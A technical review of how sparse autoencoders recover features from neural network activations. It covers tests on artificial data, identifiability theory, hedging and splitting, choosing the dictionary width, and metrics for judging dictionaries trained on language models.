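The Conjecture researchers drew 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions, so there were twice as many features as neurons. To make some features occur together, they drew one number per feature for each input from a normal distribution with random correlations between the features, and converted each number to a probability. They then reduced the probabilities exponentially along the list of features, to make some more common than others, and rescaled them to keep the average number of active features fixed. They drew each active feature's strength from a uniform distribution. The activation vector was the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength.

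Their autoencoder had a ReLU encoder, dictionary directions of length one, and an L1 penalty. The loss did not use the true directions. The researchers had thought the autoencoder might learn a dictionary that reconstructed the data well but did not match the true directions.

Recovery depended on the strength of the penalty. With 512 latents, MMCS was high for penalty coefficients from roughly 0.03 to 0.3. At lower values the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations well, but its directions were wrong. At much higher values no latents fired. With the coefficient fixed at 0.1, dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features recovered almost all the directions, and MMCS fell slowly as the dictionary grew.

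They also found that larger dictionaries needed larger L1 coefficients. This is probably partly because they divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which one of them later called a mistake. At a fixed coefficient, the dictionary with eight times as many latents had only an eighth of the penalty on each. The slow fall in MMCS may have the same cause.

The experiment also suggested ways to tell whether recovery had succeeded without knowing the true directions. Dead latents almost never appeared when there were no more latents than features, but they did appear when the dictionary or the penalty became too large. Both parts of the loss also stayed nearly flat over a range of penalties, and recovery was good in that range.

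The researchers also compared dictionaries of different sizes, using the smaller one in place of the true directions in MMCS. They reasoned that two dictionaries containing all the true directions would agree, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. A dictionary that is too small has to combine features or leave some out, so it agrees less well with a larger one. If both are too large, their surplus latents have nothing in common and lower the score. On the artificial data, agreement peaked where the smaller dictionary had the right size and a suitable penalty. The corresponding plots for a small language model looked different.

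Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes is weaker evidence of correct recovery when training favours a particular wrong answer. Absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another, so dictionaries of several sizes could all absorb the same feature. The 2022 data had correlated features but no strict hierarchy, so it did not test this case.

### When only one dictionary fits the data

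Agreement is evidence of recovery only if the data and the assumptions are consistent with only one dictionary, a property called identifiability. For example, suppose that exactly two features are active on every input and the layer has many neurons. Activation vectors with features 1 and 2 lie in the plane spanned by their directions, d₁ and d₂, and those with features 1 and 3 lie in the plane spanned by d₁ and d₃. If the three directions are linearly independent, these planes meet only along the line of d₁. If every pair of features occurs, any other dictionary of the same size that also uses two latents per input has to produce the same planes, and therefore the same lines where they meet.

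The argument fails if the features are not sparse enough. When as many features are active as there are neurons, their directions usually span the whole space, and there are no smaller planes to compare. Features must also occur in enough different combinations, though they need not be independent. If feature 1 never appears without feature 2, the data determine only the plane their directions span, and other directions in that plane can replace d₁. Their relative strengths must also vary, because two features that are always active in the same proportion trace out a single line.

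This argument also assumes that N and k are known. If they are not, a dictionary with composite latents can fit the same data with fewer active latents.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a version of this for autoencoders. They compare two autoencoders of the same size that were trained separately on the same kind of data. The theorem has four conditions:

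- Both have a reconstruction error of at most ε on almost every input.
- The directions of the latents active on any two inputs, taken together, roughly preserve the length of every combination of values. This is the restricted isometry condition from compressed sensing, applied only to combinations that occur in the data.
- For any two latents, some pairs of inputs have only one of them in common. Other pairs of inputs have no active latents in common, with one of the two latents active on each input.
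- The values of the latents that are active together vary enough to fill a region of the space.

The two dictionaries and their latent values then agree up to order and sign, within an error that shrinks to zero as ε does.

Features of text can break the third condition. Every input with the feature "short" also has the feature "starts with S", so two inputs can never share only "short". But the theorem applies the condition to latents. Once the latent for "short" has absorbed "starts with S", it no longer fires together with the latent for "starts with S", and the two can satisfy the condition. Two autoencoders could therefore meet all the requirements and agree on a dictionary with absorption. The theorem is about agreement between runs, and it would imply that they recover the true features only if those features also met the conditions.

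The first condition is also hard to satisfy. The theorem is most informative when the autoencoder's error is close to zero, but on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained had average squared errors of 0.148 to 0.179 on activation vectors scaled to length one.

They prove separately that, for some dictionaries, any encoder has an alternative that uses the same dictionary and reconstructs equally accurately but turns on different latents for some inputs. The triangle is a simple example if latents may be negative, since (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same activation vector.

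### What has been proved about autoencoder training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error is the true one. Their autoencoder has no biases or L1 penalty, uses the same vectors in its encoder and decoder, and has at least as many latents as there are features. The features are independent, equally likely to be active, and never negative.

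If the overlapping features form antipodal pairs or polygons, the true dictionary is one of the solutions with the lowest error, but the latents can still have the wrong values. For the triangle with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. The triangle always loses the amount common to all three strengths, but a better encoder could return 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues claim that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features. The directions in this example are correct, so here their claim rests on the inaccurate latent values.

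Their positive result covers features so sparse that an input almost never contains more than one. In that case, if no two feature directions have a positive overlap, the true dictionary minimizes the error and the latents have the right values. If there are exactly as many latents as features, this solution is unique up to the order of the latents.

Language models are far from meeting these conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that about 200 features are active per token in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and features such as "Christmas" and "December" are not independent. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions overlap positively. In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can satisfy this, so the theorem cannot apply to a layer that stores more than two features per neuron. Even the pentagon from the toy models fails the condition, because its neighbouring directions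 overlap positively.

Cui and colleagues tested how sparsity affects recovery with 200 features, 20 neurons and 200 latents, using directions from a trained toy model. As the features became sparser, each latent responded to fewer of them on average. They also tried giving less weight in the reconstruction error to neurons that seemed to mix more features. When features were common, this brought the latents closer to the true values and left the error in reconstructing the activations about the same.

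Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) examine solutions that reconstruct well without recovering the features in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They also assume that activations are exact sums of feature directions with non-negative strengths, and they leave out biases. They approximate the full loss with the loss on inputs with a single active feature. They bound the error when each feature is active with probability at most 1/N, so an input has at most one active feature on average, but real activations break this condition as well.

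When an autoencoder has more latents than there are features, many different weight settings bring this approximate loss to zero. In one demonstration with four known features, an autoencoder reached almost zero loss although none of its directions matched a true one. This can happen only if at least two latents are active on some inputs that have only one feature, because a single active latent would have to point in the feature's direction to reconstruct the input exactly. The demonstration therefore fits the earlier finding that a loose limit on active latents allows copying.

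Tang and colleagues also describe how training can get stuck before the loss reaches zero. Suppose two perpendicular features never occur together, and the autoencoder has two latents. One latent fires for both features and reconstructs each as (1/2, 1/2), while the other is dead. The squared error is 1/2 for each feature, or 1 in total. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder of the active latent does not reduce this error. If the active latent reconstructed one feature perfectly and missed the other, the total would still be 1. Lowering the error requires the dead latent, which receives no gradient. This is one reason resampling dead latents helps.

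Feature anchoring, a proposed method, fixes some of the autoencoder's directions to known feature directions, and it reportedly improves recovery. To use it on a language model, researchers would first need reliable directions for some of the model's features.

Even if the right dictionary minimizes the loss, training may not find it. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove that a particular training algorithm recovers the true features. Their data model treats each activation vector as an exact sum of a few feature directions with non-negative coefficients. There may be more features than neurons, but the number of features can grow only polynomially with the number of neurons.

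Their algorithm adjusts each latent's bias during training, instead of using an L1 penalty, to keep the latent's activity sparse without letting it die. They prove that this recovers all the features under their statistical model and some further conditions. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, they used an improved variant that adapts the biases in groups. They report a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction error, and more consistent latents across runs than the methods they compared it with. The proof applies to that experiment only if the model's activations satisfy its assumptions. It is already doubtful that a language model's activations are exact sums of features, and the circular arrangement of days and months, if real, would also fall outside the statistical model.

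Shi and colleagues argue that applying such a theorem to a trained network requires either checking the theorem's assumptions or proving that recovery still works when they fail. Finding a latent whose meaning people can recognize does neither. The negative results also call for caution, since they show failures in particular models, not in every trained dictionary.

### Tests with many known features

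Nelson and colleagues tested their theory on artificial activations with 768 dimensions, 4,096 known directions and 40 active features per input. In one data set the directions were random, and in the other they were clustered, so related directions overlapped more. They trained several copies of each autoencoder from different random starts, then paired the copies' latents one to one to compare them.

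The table gives the average cosine similarity between paired directions, followed by the overlap in active latents. The overlap is the number of latents active in both copies on an input, divided by the number active in at least one.

| Autoencoder | Random directions | Clustered directions |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606; 0.113 | 0.633; 0.149 |
| TopK with negative values allowed | 0.935; 0.487 | 0.804; 0.393 |
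| The same, with a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.933; 0.487 | 0.843; 0.497 |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.999; 0.997 | 0.932; 0.873 |

The low scores for ordinary TopK are weak evidence of how it performs on non-negative features, because the strengths in this test could be negative. An autoencoder with non-negative latents needed two latents for each direction, or 8,192 in total, and ordinary TopK had only 4,096.

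With random directions and negative values allowed, two copies of the autoencoder had nearly the same dictionary but shared only about half of their active latents. Replacing the trained encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, while keeping the dictionaries, raised the overlap in active latents from 0.487 to 0.914. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the one-pass encoder. The penalty on overlapping directions helped only when the directions were clustered.

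These scores compare the copies only with one another, even though the researchers knew the true directions. The five-step encoder also had an error of just 0.001 on the random directions, which would be hard to reach with a badly wrong dictionary. On the clustered directions the error was 0.040 and agreement was lower, so the evidence for recovery is weaker there.

The artificial benchmark SynthSAEBench has about 21 features per dimension, compared with about five in this test and two in the 2022 experiment. Chanin and his colleagues ran much smaller experiments on hierarchical and correlated features, but they isolated failures that a test with independent features cannot reveal.

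### Right direction, inactive latent

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, tests whether a latent with the right direction also responds to its feature. It uses a toy model with 32 features and eight neurons, in which each feature is active on 5% of inputs. The model stored 22 features and dropped the ten least important. The audit then used autoencoders with 128 latents to try to recover the 22 from the eight activations. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature's. The table shows averages over three runs.

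| Autoencoder | Average L0 | Reconstruction error | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 4 | 4.00 | 0.01064 | 1.00 |
| TopK, K = 6 | 6.00 | 0.00166 | 0.53 |
| TopK, K = 9 | 8.99 | 0.00060 | 0.23 |
| TopK, K = 13 | 12.92 | 0.00031 | 0.11 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 4.42 | 0.01427 | 0.77 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.03 | 7.90 | 0.00515 | 0.27 |

Raising K from 4 to 13 reduced the reconstruction error by a factor of 34, but the share of features recovered fell from 100% to about 11%. A dictionary of 128 random directions in eight dimensions would also match about 11% of the features at this cosine, so the autoencoder did no better than chance at K = 13. Poor recovery is expected when the limit on active latents is this loose, since only about one stored feature is active on an average input.

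*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* also measured shrinkage by keeping each autoencoder's choice of active latents and optimizing only their values. In the L1 autoencoder with λ = 0.1, the active values rose by 22.5% on average and the squared error fell by 91%. In the TopK autoencoder with K = 4, the average value hardly changed, but the error still fell by 65%, so its individual values were not optimal either.

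For the causal tests, the audit retrained the autoencoders with K = 4 and K = 13 under stricter numerical settings. It then presented each stored feature alone on 500 inputs. At K = 4, all 22 features had a matching direction, but two of the matched latents never fired. At K = 13, 18 features had a match, and three of those latents never fired. The abstract's much higher figure of up to 77% comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 pairs, including those with a cosine below 0.9.

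The two latents that failed at K = 4 had cosines above 0.999 in absolute value. Both failures came from antipodal pairs. For example, features 1 and 8 point in opposite directions, and the latent closest to both, number 78, lies along their shared axis. Because a latent cannot be negative, it fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. The three failures at K = 13 have the same cause.

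When latents cannot be negative, a latent that points opposite to a feature is not a match for it. The audit counted such latents as matches because it ignored the sign of the cosine. MMCS keeps the sign and would not have paired latent 78 with feature 8. The audit also examined only the closest latent for each feature, so another of the 128 latents may have responded to feature 8. These five failures are therefore a strong argument for checking the sign, but weaker evidence that a correctly aligned latent often stays inactive.

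Ablating latent 78 by setting it to zero had no effect on feature 8, because the latent was already at zero. But steering it to a negative value raised the toy model's output for feature 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the outputs for the other features on average. A latent's direction can therefore be useful for changing a feature even when the latent's activity does not indicate whether the feature is present.

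Among latents that did fire, those with a closer geometric match usually had a more specific effect when ablated. The correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of this specificity was 0.86 at K = 4 and 0.47 at K = 13, the worse autoencoder. These numbers come from one toy model and one run per autoencoder. The share of features matched at K = 13 also jumped from about 11% in the earlier runs to 82% (18 of 22), so the exact rates are not reliable. The paper attributes changes in its counts to the new numerical settings, which caused training to produce different weights.

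### From artificial data to a language model

Success on artificial data shows that an autoencoder can recover features when activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, but not that a language model's activations have this form. Failure can be more informative, because if a method mixes up a few clean, hierarchical features, more data or a larger dictionary may not fix the problem.

The Conjecture researchers listed several ways their artificial data might differ from real activations. Real data may contain noise, and a feature may correspond to a range of directions instead of one. It may also have far more than two features per neuron, and how often they occur may vary more. The artificial directions could also have negative components, while the activations of MLP neurons are usually positive. In reply to a comment, the researchers agreed that there was no principled reason to give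 all features the same scale.

Improvements on artificial data do not always carry over to real language models. The five-step encoder gave nearly identical dictionaries in the artificial-data test by Nelson and colleagues. On Pythia-160M, it gave the least consistent dictionaries of their four designs, although it still had the lowest reconstruction error.

The July 2026 audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, also tried its tests on a published autoencoder for GPT-2. Because the true directions were not available, it estimated a direction for each of 83 concepts from eight prompts that involved the concept and eight that did not. Even with the required cosine lowered from 0.9 to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The autoencoder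 may lack separate latents for these concepts, or the prompts may have given poor estimates of their directions, and the cosines alone are not enough to tell which.

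## Choosing the width when the number of features is unknown

In the tests on artificial data, researchers knew the number of features, N, and could give the autoencoder that many latents. Nobody knows N for a language model, so the number of latents, m, is a guess, and guesses have ranged from about a hundred to tens of millions. A dictionary that is too narrow cannot give every feature its own latent, and a very wide one can split features into parts.

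### Too few latents

If m is smaller than N, some features get no latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when these missing features are correlated with features that do have latents, the latents don't each represent a single feature. A latent can lower the average reconstruction error by adding part of a missing feature that tends to occur with its own, or by subtracting part of one that tends not to. They call this hedging.

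Their smallest experiment used two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with a single latent. Feature 1 was active on a quarter of inputs, and the researchers varied how feature 2 depended on it. A short calculation predicts their result. Suppose the latent fires at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is active. The squared error is lowest if the autoencoder outputs the average value of feature 2 separately for inputs with and without feature 1. The constant b then holds the average for inputs without feature 1, and the latent's direction adds the difference between the two averages.

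| Relation between the features | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is present / absent | Best amount of feature 2 in the latent | What the trained latent contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Feature 2 implies feature 1 | 20% / 0% | +0.2 | A positive part of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% / 10% | +0.1 | A positive part, if the L1 penalty was low |
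| Negatively correlated | 10% / 20% | −0.1 | A negative part |

In the independent case, b contained feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, as the calculation predicts. When feature 2 implied feature 1, the latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. The proportion was slightly higher than 0.2 because training also mixed feature 2 into the encoder, so the latent fired more strongly when both features were present. If the encoder and decoder share one vector and have no biases, the best proportion is 0.236. The average squared error on inputs with feature 1 is then 0.153, compared with 0.2 for a latent that represents feature 1 alone.

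A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging only for the positively correlated features. In that case, feature 2 sometimes occurs alone, and a mixed latent fires on those inputs too, which adds to the penalty. In the other cases, mixing does not make the latent fire more often. Adding a second latent prevented hedging for both pairs of correlated features, but when one feature implies the other, widening the dictionary this way replaces hedging with absorption.

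To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with widths from 128 to 65,536. After 250 million tokens, they copied each autoencoder, added 64 latents to the copy, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent's direction had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how much of the difference between the two versions of each old direction lay in the space spanned by the 64 new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

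This measure was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and it never reached zero. Part of the decline may come from the measure itself, because it averages over all the old latents, and 64 new latents can be related to only a few of 65,536. In a single case that is easier to interpret, the researchers added one latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction fired on "rel", the HTML attribute that mainly appears in such links.

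### Splitting

As m grows, several more specific latents often replace a single one. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They followed one example across dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same 512 neurons. With 512 latents, a single latent fired on all tokens of base64 strings. With 4,096, three latents together covered the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. It responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces, which led the researchers to decode the strings that most activated each latent. Only the third latent's strings contained readable ASCII text. With 16,384 latents, the dictionary had many more than three for base64.

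The latents for letters and digits also differ in the next tokens they predict. After a single digit, the language model lowers the probability that the next token is a digit, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into one token. The autoencoder learned only from activations, not from the model's predictions, so this difference is independent evidence that the distinction between letters and digits matters to the network.

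When latents split in a wider dictionary, a more specific latent can come from more than one broader latent. The 512-latent dictionary, for example, had three latents for technical writing. Wider dictionaries had more specific latents that separated "the" from "a" in such text, and abstract algebra from gravitation, and some of these drew on several of the broader ones.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealized set of features, many of them in tight clusters. A narrower dictionary would cover each cluster with fewer, less specific latents. They expect the features in a cluster to have similar directions because those features have similar effects on the output. For example, features that fire on periods in different contexts would all predict a space and a capital letter. If this is right, the exact width matters less, and a narrow dictionary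 is a useful summary of a wide one.

However, the training loss does not guarantee that splitting stops at the idealized set, because with unlimited latents a lookup table would have a lower loss. Splitting could still stop if the training data ran out or training failed to find the sparser solutions, but the width at which it stopped would not be an estimate of N.

One method proposed with the 2022 experiment for finding the right width was to compare dictionaries of different sizes using the mean max cosine similarity. Researchers who replicated that experiment in 2023 also tried this method on a six-layer transformer with 128 neurons in each MLP layer. They matched the latents in each dictionary with the closest ones in larger dictionaries, and the similarities fell into two groups. Some latents had a very similar counterpart, while the rest had cosine similarities of about 0.25 to 0.4,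 roughly what random directions would give. Both groups grew with dictionary size, but the second grew faster.

More training raised the number of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9, but too slowly to tell whether the dictionaries would ever fully agree. The two distinct groups are evidence that some directions do not depend on the width, but not of how many, because the number of matched latents was still rising. The transformer was also a weak language model, with a perplexity of about 170.

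### Rarer concepts in wider dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three much wider dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, with nothing comparable nearby in the smallest, so widening the dictionary did more than split existing latents.

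The language model could list every London borough, but even in the widest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. To see what determined whether a concept had its own latent, they examined 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have one. In all three dictionaries, the chance of having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

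About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents in the three dictionaries were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of these may fire too rarely to be seen in a sample of that size. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent. Templeton and colleagues extrapolated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

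This rule relates the width to the rarest concept a researcher wants to isolate, but it doesn't show how many features the network has. The autoencoders were trained on text that closely resembled the language model's own training text, so the threshold could reflect either what the network had learned or how many examples the autoencoder had seen. A combination of latents may also represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

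Training loss did not show where to stop widening the dictionary either. Over the range Templeton and colleagues tested, the loss kept falling as a power law in the amount of computation, and the best number of latents kept rising. Researchers can use these trends to choose a dictionary width for a given compute budget, but that width is a different quantity from N.

### The argument that no width is right

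Leask (2025) argues in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the search for one correct dictionary is mistaken. A canonical set of units would be unique, complete and atomic (no unit could be broken down further). Two experiments test completeness and atomicity.

The first, called stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these, which Leask calls novel latents, improve the smaller autoencoder's performance when added, so they carry information that it lacked. Others, the reconstruction latents, behave much like latents already in the smaller dictionary and can replace them. Adding a reconstruction latent without removing its counterpart would count the same thing twice. Suppose the smaller dictionary already reconstructs a feature of value 1 perfectly. Adding a copy of its latent raises the output to 2 and the squared error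 from 0 to 1, while replacing the original with the copy leaves the error at 0. Since there are novel latents, the smaller dictionaries are incomplete.

The second experiment trains another sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. A meta-SAE split the "Einstein" latent into "German", "physicist" and other parts. Leask found that latents in a large dictionary often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one. Widening a dictionary to make it more complete therefore also adds latents that are not atomic.

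Both results have a weaker interpretation. A novel latent may be a composite of features that often occur together, rather than a feature the smaller dictionary missed. A direction that decomposes into others, such as the "Einstein" direction, may still belong to a single neuron of the wider model.

The experiments are good evidence against treating any one trained dictionary as the list of the wider model's neurons, but they do not rule out such a list. Leask recommends either developing other methods to find canonical units or choosing a width to suit the task. In the base64 example, someone who wants to detect any kind of encoded string would prefer the dictionary with 512 latents, while someone looking for hidden readable text would need the one with 4,096.

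### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoid choosing a single width by training several at once. They order the latents and require the first few to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on up to the full dictionary. With nested sizes M₁ < M₂ < … < m, the loss is

loss = Σᵣ βᵣ (‖x − x̂ᵣ‖² + λSᵣ)

Here x̂ᵣ is the reconstruction from the first Mᵣ latents, Sᵣ is their sparsity penalty, and βᵣ is the weight of level r. In the original design, every βᵣ is 1. The earliest latents contribute to every reconstruction, so training tends to give them common, general meanings.

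Nesting works against absorption. Suppose "starts with S" has a latent in the innermost level and "short" has one only in an outer level. If the general latent stops firing on "short", the outer latent can make up for it in the full reconstruction, but the inner reconstruction doesn't include that latent, so its loss rises. But each inner level is itself a narrow autoencoder, and Chanin and colleagues point out that it therefore hedges, mixing parts of the specific features into the general latent.

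Absorption subtracts specific features from the general latent's encoder vector and hedging adds them, so Chanin and colleagues tried to cancel the two errors by reducing the weight of the inner level. In a test with one general feature and three specific ones that implied it, a weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly. A weight of zero produced absorption, and a very high weight produced hedging.

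They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with five nested levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents. They gave the outermost level a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by a constant for each step inward. A constant of about 0.75, which leaves the innermost level with a weight of 0.32, did better than both an ordinary autoencoder and a standard Matryoshka autoencoder on several SAEBench tests. Higher weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, while 0.75 did better on another test that should measure much the same thing, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance the errors for every feature at once.

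Nested dictionaries fit the view that features form a hierarchy. On this view, "place", "San Francisco" and "Golden Gate Bridge" could each have a neuron in the wider model, and a narrow dictionary would contain mainly the general features. Splitting would then add detail, and the broader latents would still be correct. N would include the features at every level, and k would also rise, since one mention of the bridge would activate all three.

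This answers part of Leask's argument, because a latent that decomposes into broader ones may be lower in the hierarchy. But the researcher still has to guess the outermost width and choose the sizes in between. Bricken and colleagues' mathematics latents complicate this further, because a specific latent that draws on several broader ones has no single parent.

### Features that are not single directions

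So far, this report has treated every feature as having one direction and one strength. Engels and colleagues reported features that don't fit this description, including circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. The position on the circle indicates the day or month, so Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* cites their work as a challenge to the assumption that features are directions.

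If the days of the week are seven fixed points on a circle, seven latents would be enough, one for each day. They would reconstruct the days perfectly, but only the angles between their directions would show the circular order. If the activations vary continuously around the circle, as they might for the time of day, no finite number of latents is the natural choice.

Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1, and q latents have evenly spaced directions in its plane. If only one latent may be active at a time, each latent has to approximate all the positions nearest to it. If two neighboring latents may be active, they can reproduce every position between their directions exactly, but their combined L1 norm exceeds 1 there. The table gives the average squared error in the first case and the highest L1 norm in the second.

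| Latents on the circle (q) | Average squared error, one active latent | Highest L1 norm, two active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.414 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 1.110 |
| 14 | 0.017 | 1.026 |
| 28 | 0.004 | 1.006 |

Doubling the number of latents from 7 to 14, or from 14 to 28, cuts the error to about a quarter, but the error never reaches zero. The highest L1 norm also gets closer to 1 without reaching it. Extra latents therefore always lower the loss a little, whether sparsity comes from a limit on active latents or an L1 penalty. The gains shrink quickly, so in practice the latents in a dictionary of limited width would be more useful elsewhere long before q became large.

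A circle also makes N hard to define. A feature defined as a neuron in the wider model has a single value, as does a feature in the formal setup of Shi and colleagues. A continuous circle could count as one feature with two coordinates, two features, or any number of narrow ones, and more data would not settle which count is right.

### Estimating the width of the wider model

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* tries to measure the wider model's width from a trained autoencoder. Instead of counting latents, it weights each one by its share of the total activation. For latent i,

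pᵢ = (sum of |zᵢ| over all inputs) / (sum of |zⱼ| over all latents j and all inputs)

The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F ranges from 1, when one latent accounts for all the activity, to m, when all m latents have equal shares. For four latents with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28 and F is 3.6. In a layer with two neurons, F/n is then 1.8, which the paper interprets to mean that a wider model without interference would need 1.8 neurons for each neuron in the layer. It treats any ratio above 1 as lossy compression.

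To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons at different levels of sparsity. They computed reference values from the toy models' weights, then trained autoencoders with 40 latents on the activations and calculated F from the latents alone. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that F can rank toy models by how much they compress. It is weaker evidence that F is a correct count, because the reference values were estimates and the correlation would be just as high if every F were twice as large.

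F also depends on the dictionary. If the latent with a share of 0.4 splits into two latents that fire on different inputs, each with a share of 0.2, F rises from 3.6 to 4.7 and F/n from 1.8 to 2.4, although the observed network has not changed. If every latent split this way, F would double.

Bereska and colleagues tested this dependence on a small network with 64 hidden neurons that learned three simple tasks. They varied the dictionary's width from half to 16 times the number of neurons. F leveled off as the dictionary widened when λ was at least 0.1, but kept growing when λ was 0.01. At λ = 10, the penalty suppressed the latents entirely. The plateau suggests that a suitable penalty can limit splitting, at least on a task with few features, but nobody knows in advance which penalty is suitable for a language model.

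On Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents fired for one MLP layer with 512 outputs. The paper's text gives an F of 5,600 for this layer, or about 11 per output, while a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20. Both values are well below 21,000 because F gives little weight to latents that seldom fire. This is deliberate, but it means that F is not an estimate of N. Suppose the wider model has 100,000 features of equal strength, and the frequency of each is inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern common in language. Even a perfect dictionary would then give an F of about 2,900, yet the wider model needs a neuron for every feature, however rare.

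Shannon's source coding theorem gives the minimum average number of bits per symbol for a lossless code. The paper takes this as the minimum number of neurons for interference-free encoding, and derives its interpretation of F from it. If a source repeatedly emits one of four symbols with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the minimum is 1.85 bits, and codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits come close with an average of 1.9. The value 3.6 is the number of equally likely symbols that would have the same entropy. But several latents can be active at once, each with its own strength, whereas the source emits one symbol at a time. A neuron's activation is also a number rather than a choice from a fixed alphabet.

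Two small examples show that F does not give the required number of neurons. Four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 need four neurons to avoid interference, because their directions must be perpendicular, but their F of about 2.6 implies that three are enough. The triangle's three features never occur together, and a ReLU readout recovers every value exactly from two neurons. But because the features are equally common, F is 3 and F/n is 1.5, which counts as lossy compression.

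Bereska and colleagues recommend using F mainly to compare networks under identical autoencoder settings. They see some support for treating F as an absolute number in transformers that reverse short sequences. F settled at about 12 in these transformers, and performance declined when the researchers compressed the activations below that number of dimensions. They suggest that features in this task are not sparse, which would leave little room for superposition. In a language model, where sparse features can share neurons, F may not match the number of dimensions needed.

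## Judging a dictionary learned from a real network

A language model's true feature directions are unknown, so researchers have to judge its dictionary by indirect checks. Shi and colleagues grade such evidence by the strength of the claim it supports, from the weakest, that a property is present in the activations, to the strongest, that a feature explains part of the network's computation. Supporting the strongest claim requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behavior. Reconstruction quality is the easiest to measure, but it supports only weak claims about individual latents.

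### Reconstruction and its effect on predictions

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. With about 160 latents active, their BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders each explained 85% of the variance in layer 12 and 89% in layer 19.

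A small error can still do damage if it lies along a direction that later layers use. Researchers therefore also score the effect on the network's loss:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

The fraction of the loss that a dictionary recovers is (L₀ − L̂)/(L₀ − L), where L is the network's normal loss, L̂ is its loss with the reconstructed activations, and L₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents, which recovered 79% of the loss. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%.

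These percentages depend heavily on L₀, the loss when the activations are zeroed. If zeroing an MLP layer raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, an autoencoder that recovers 79% of that increase adds about 0.1 to the loss. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss from 3.0 to 11, an autoencoder there that recovers 98% adds 0.16, so it does more harm despite its higher percentage.

High fidelity shows that the latents together carry most of what the network uses at that site, but a wrong dictionary can also achieve it. In a test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues gave a BatchTopK autoencoder the correct width and L0. It explained about 67% of the variance, but only three features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features in the same test.

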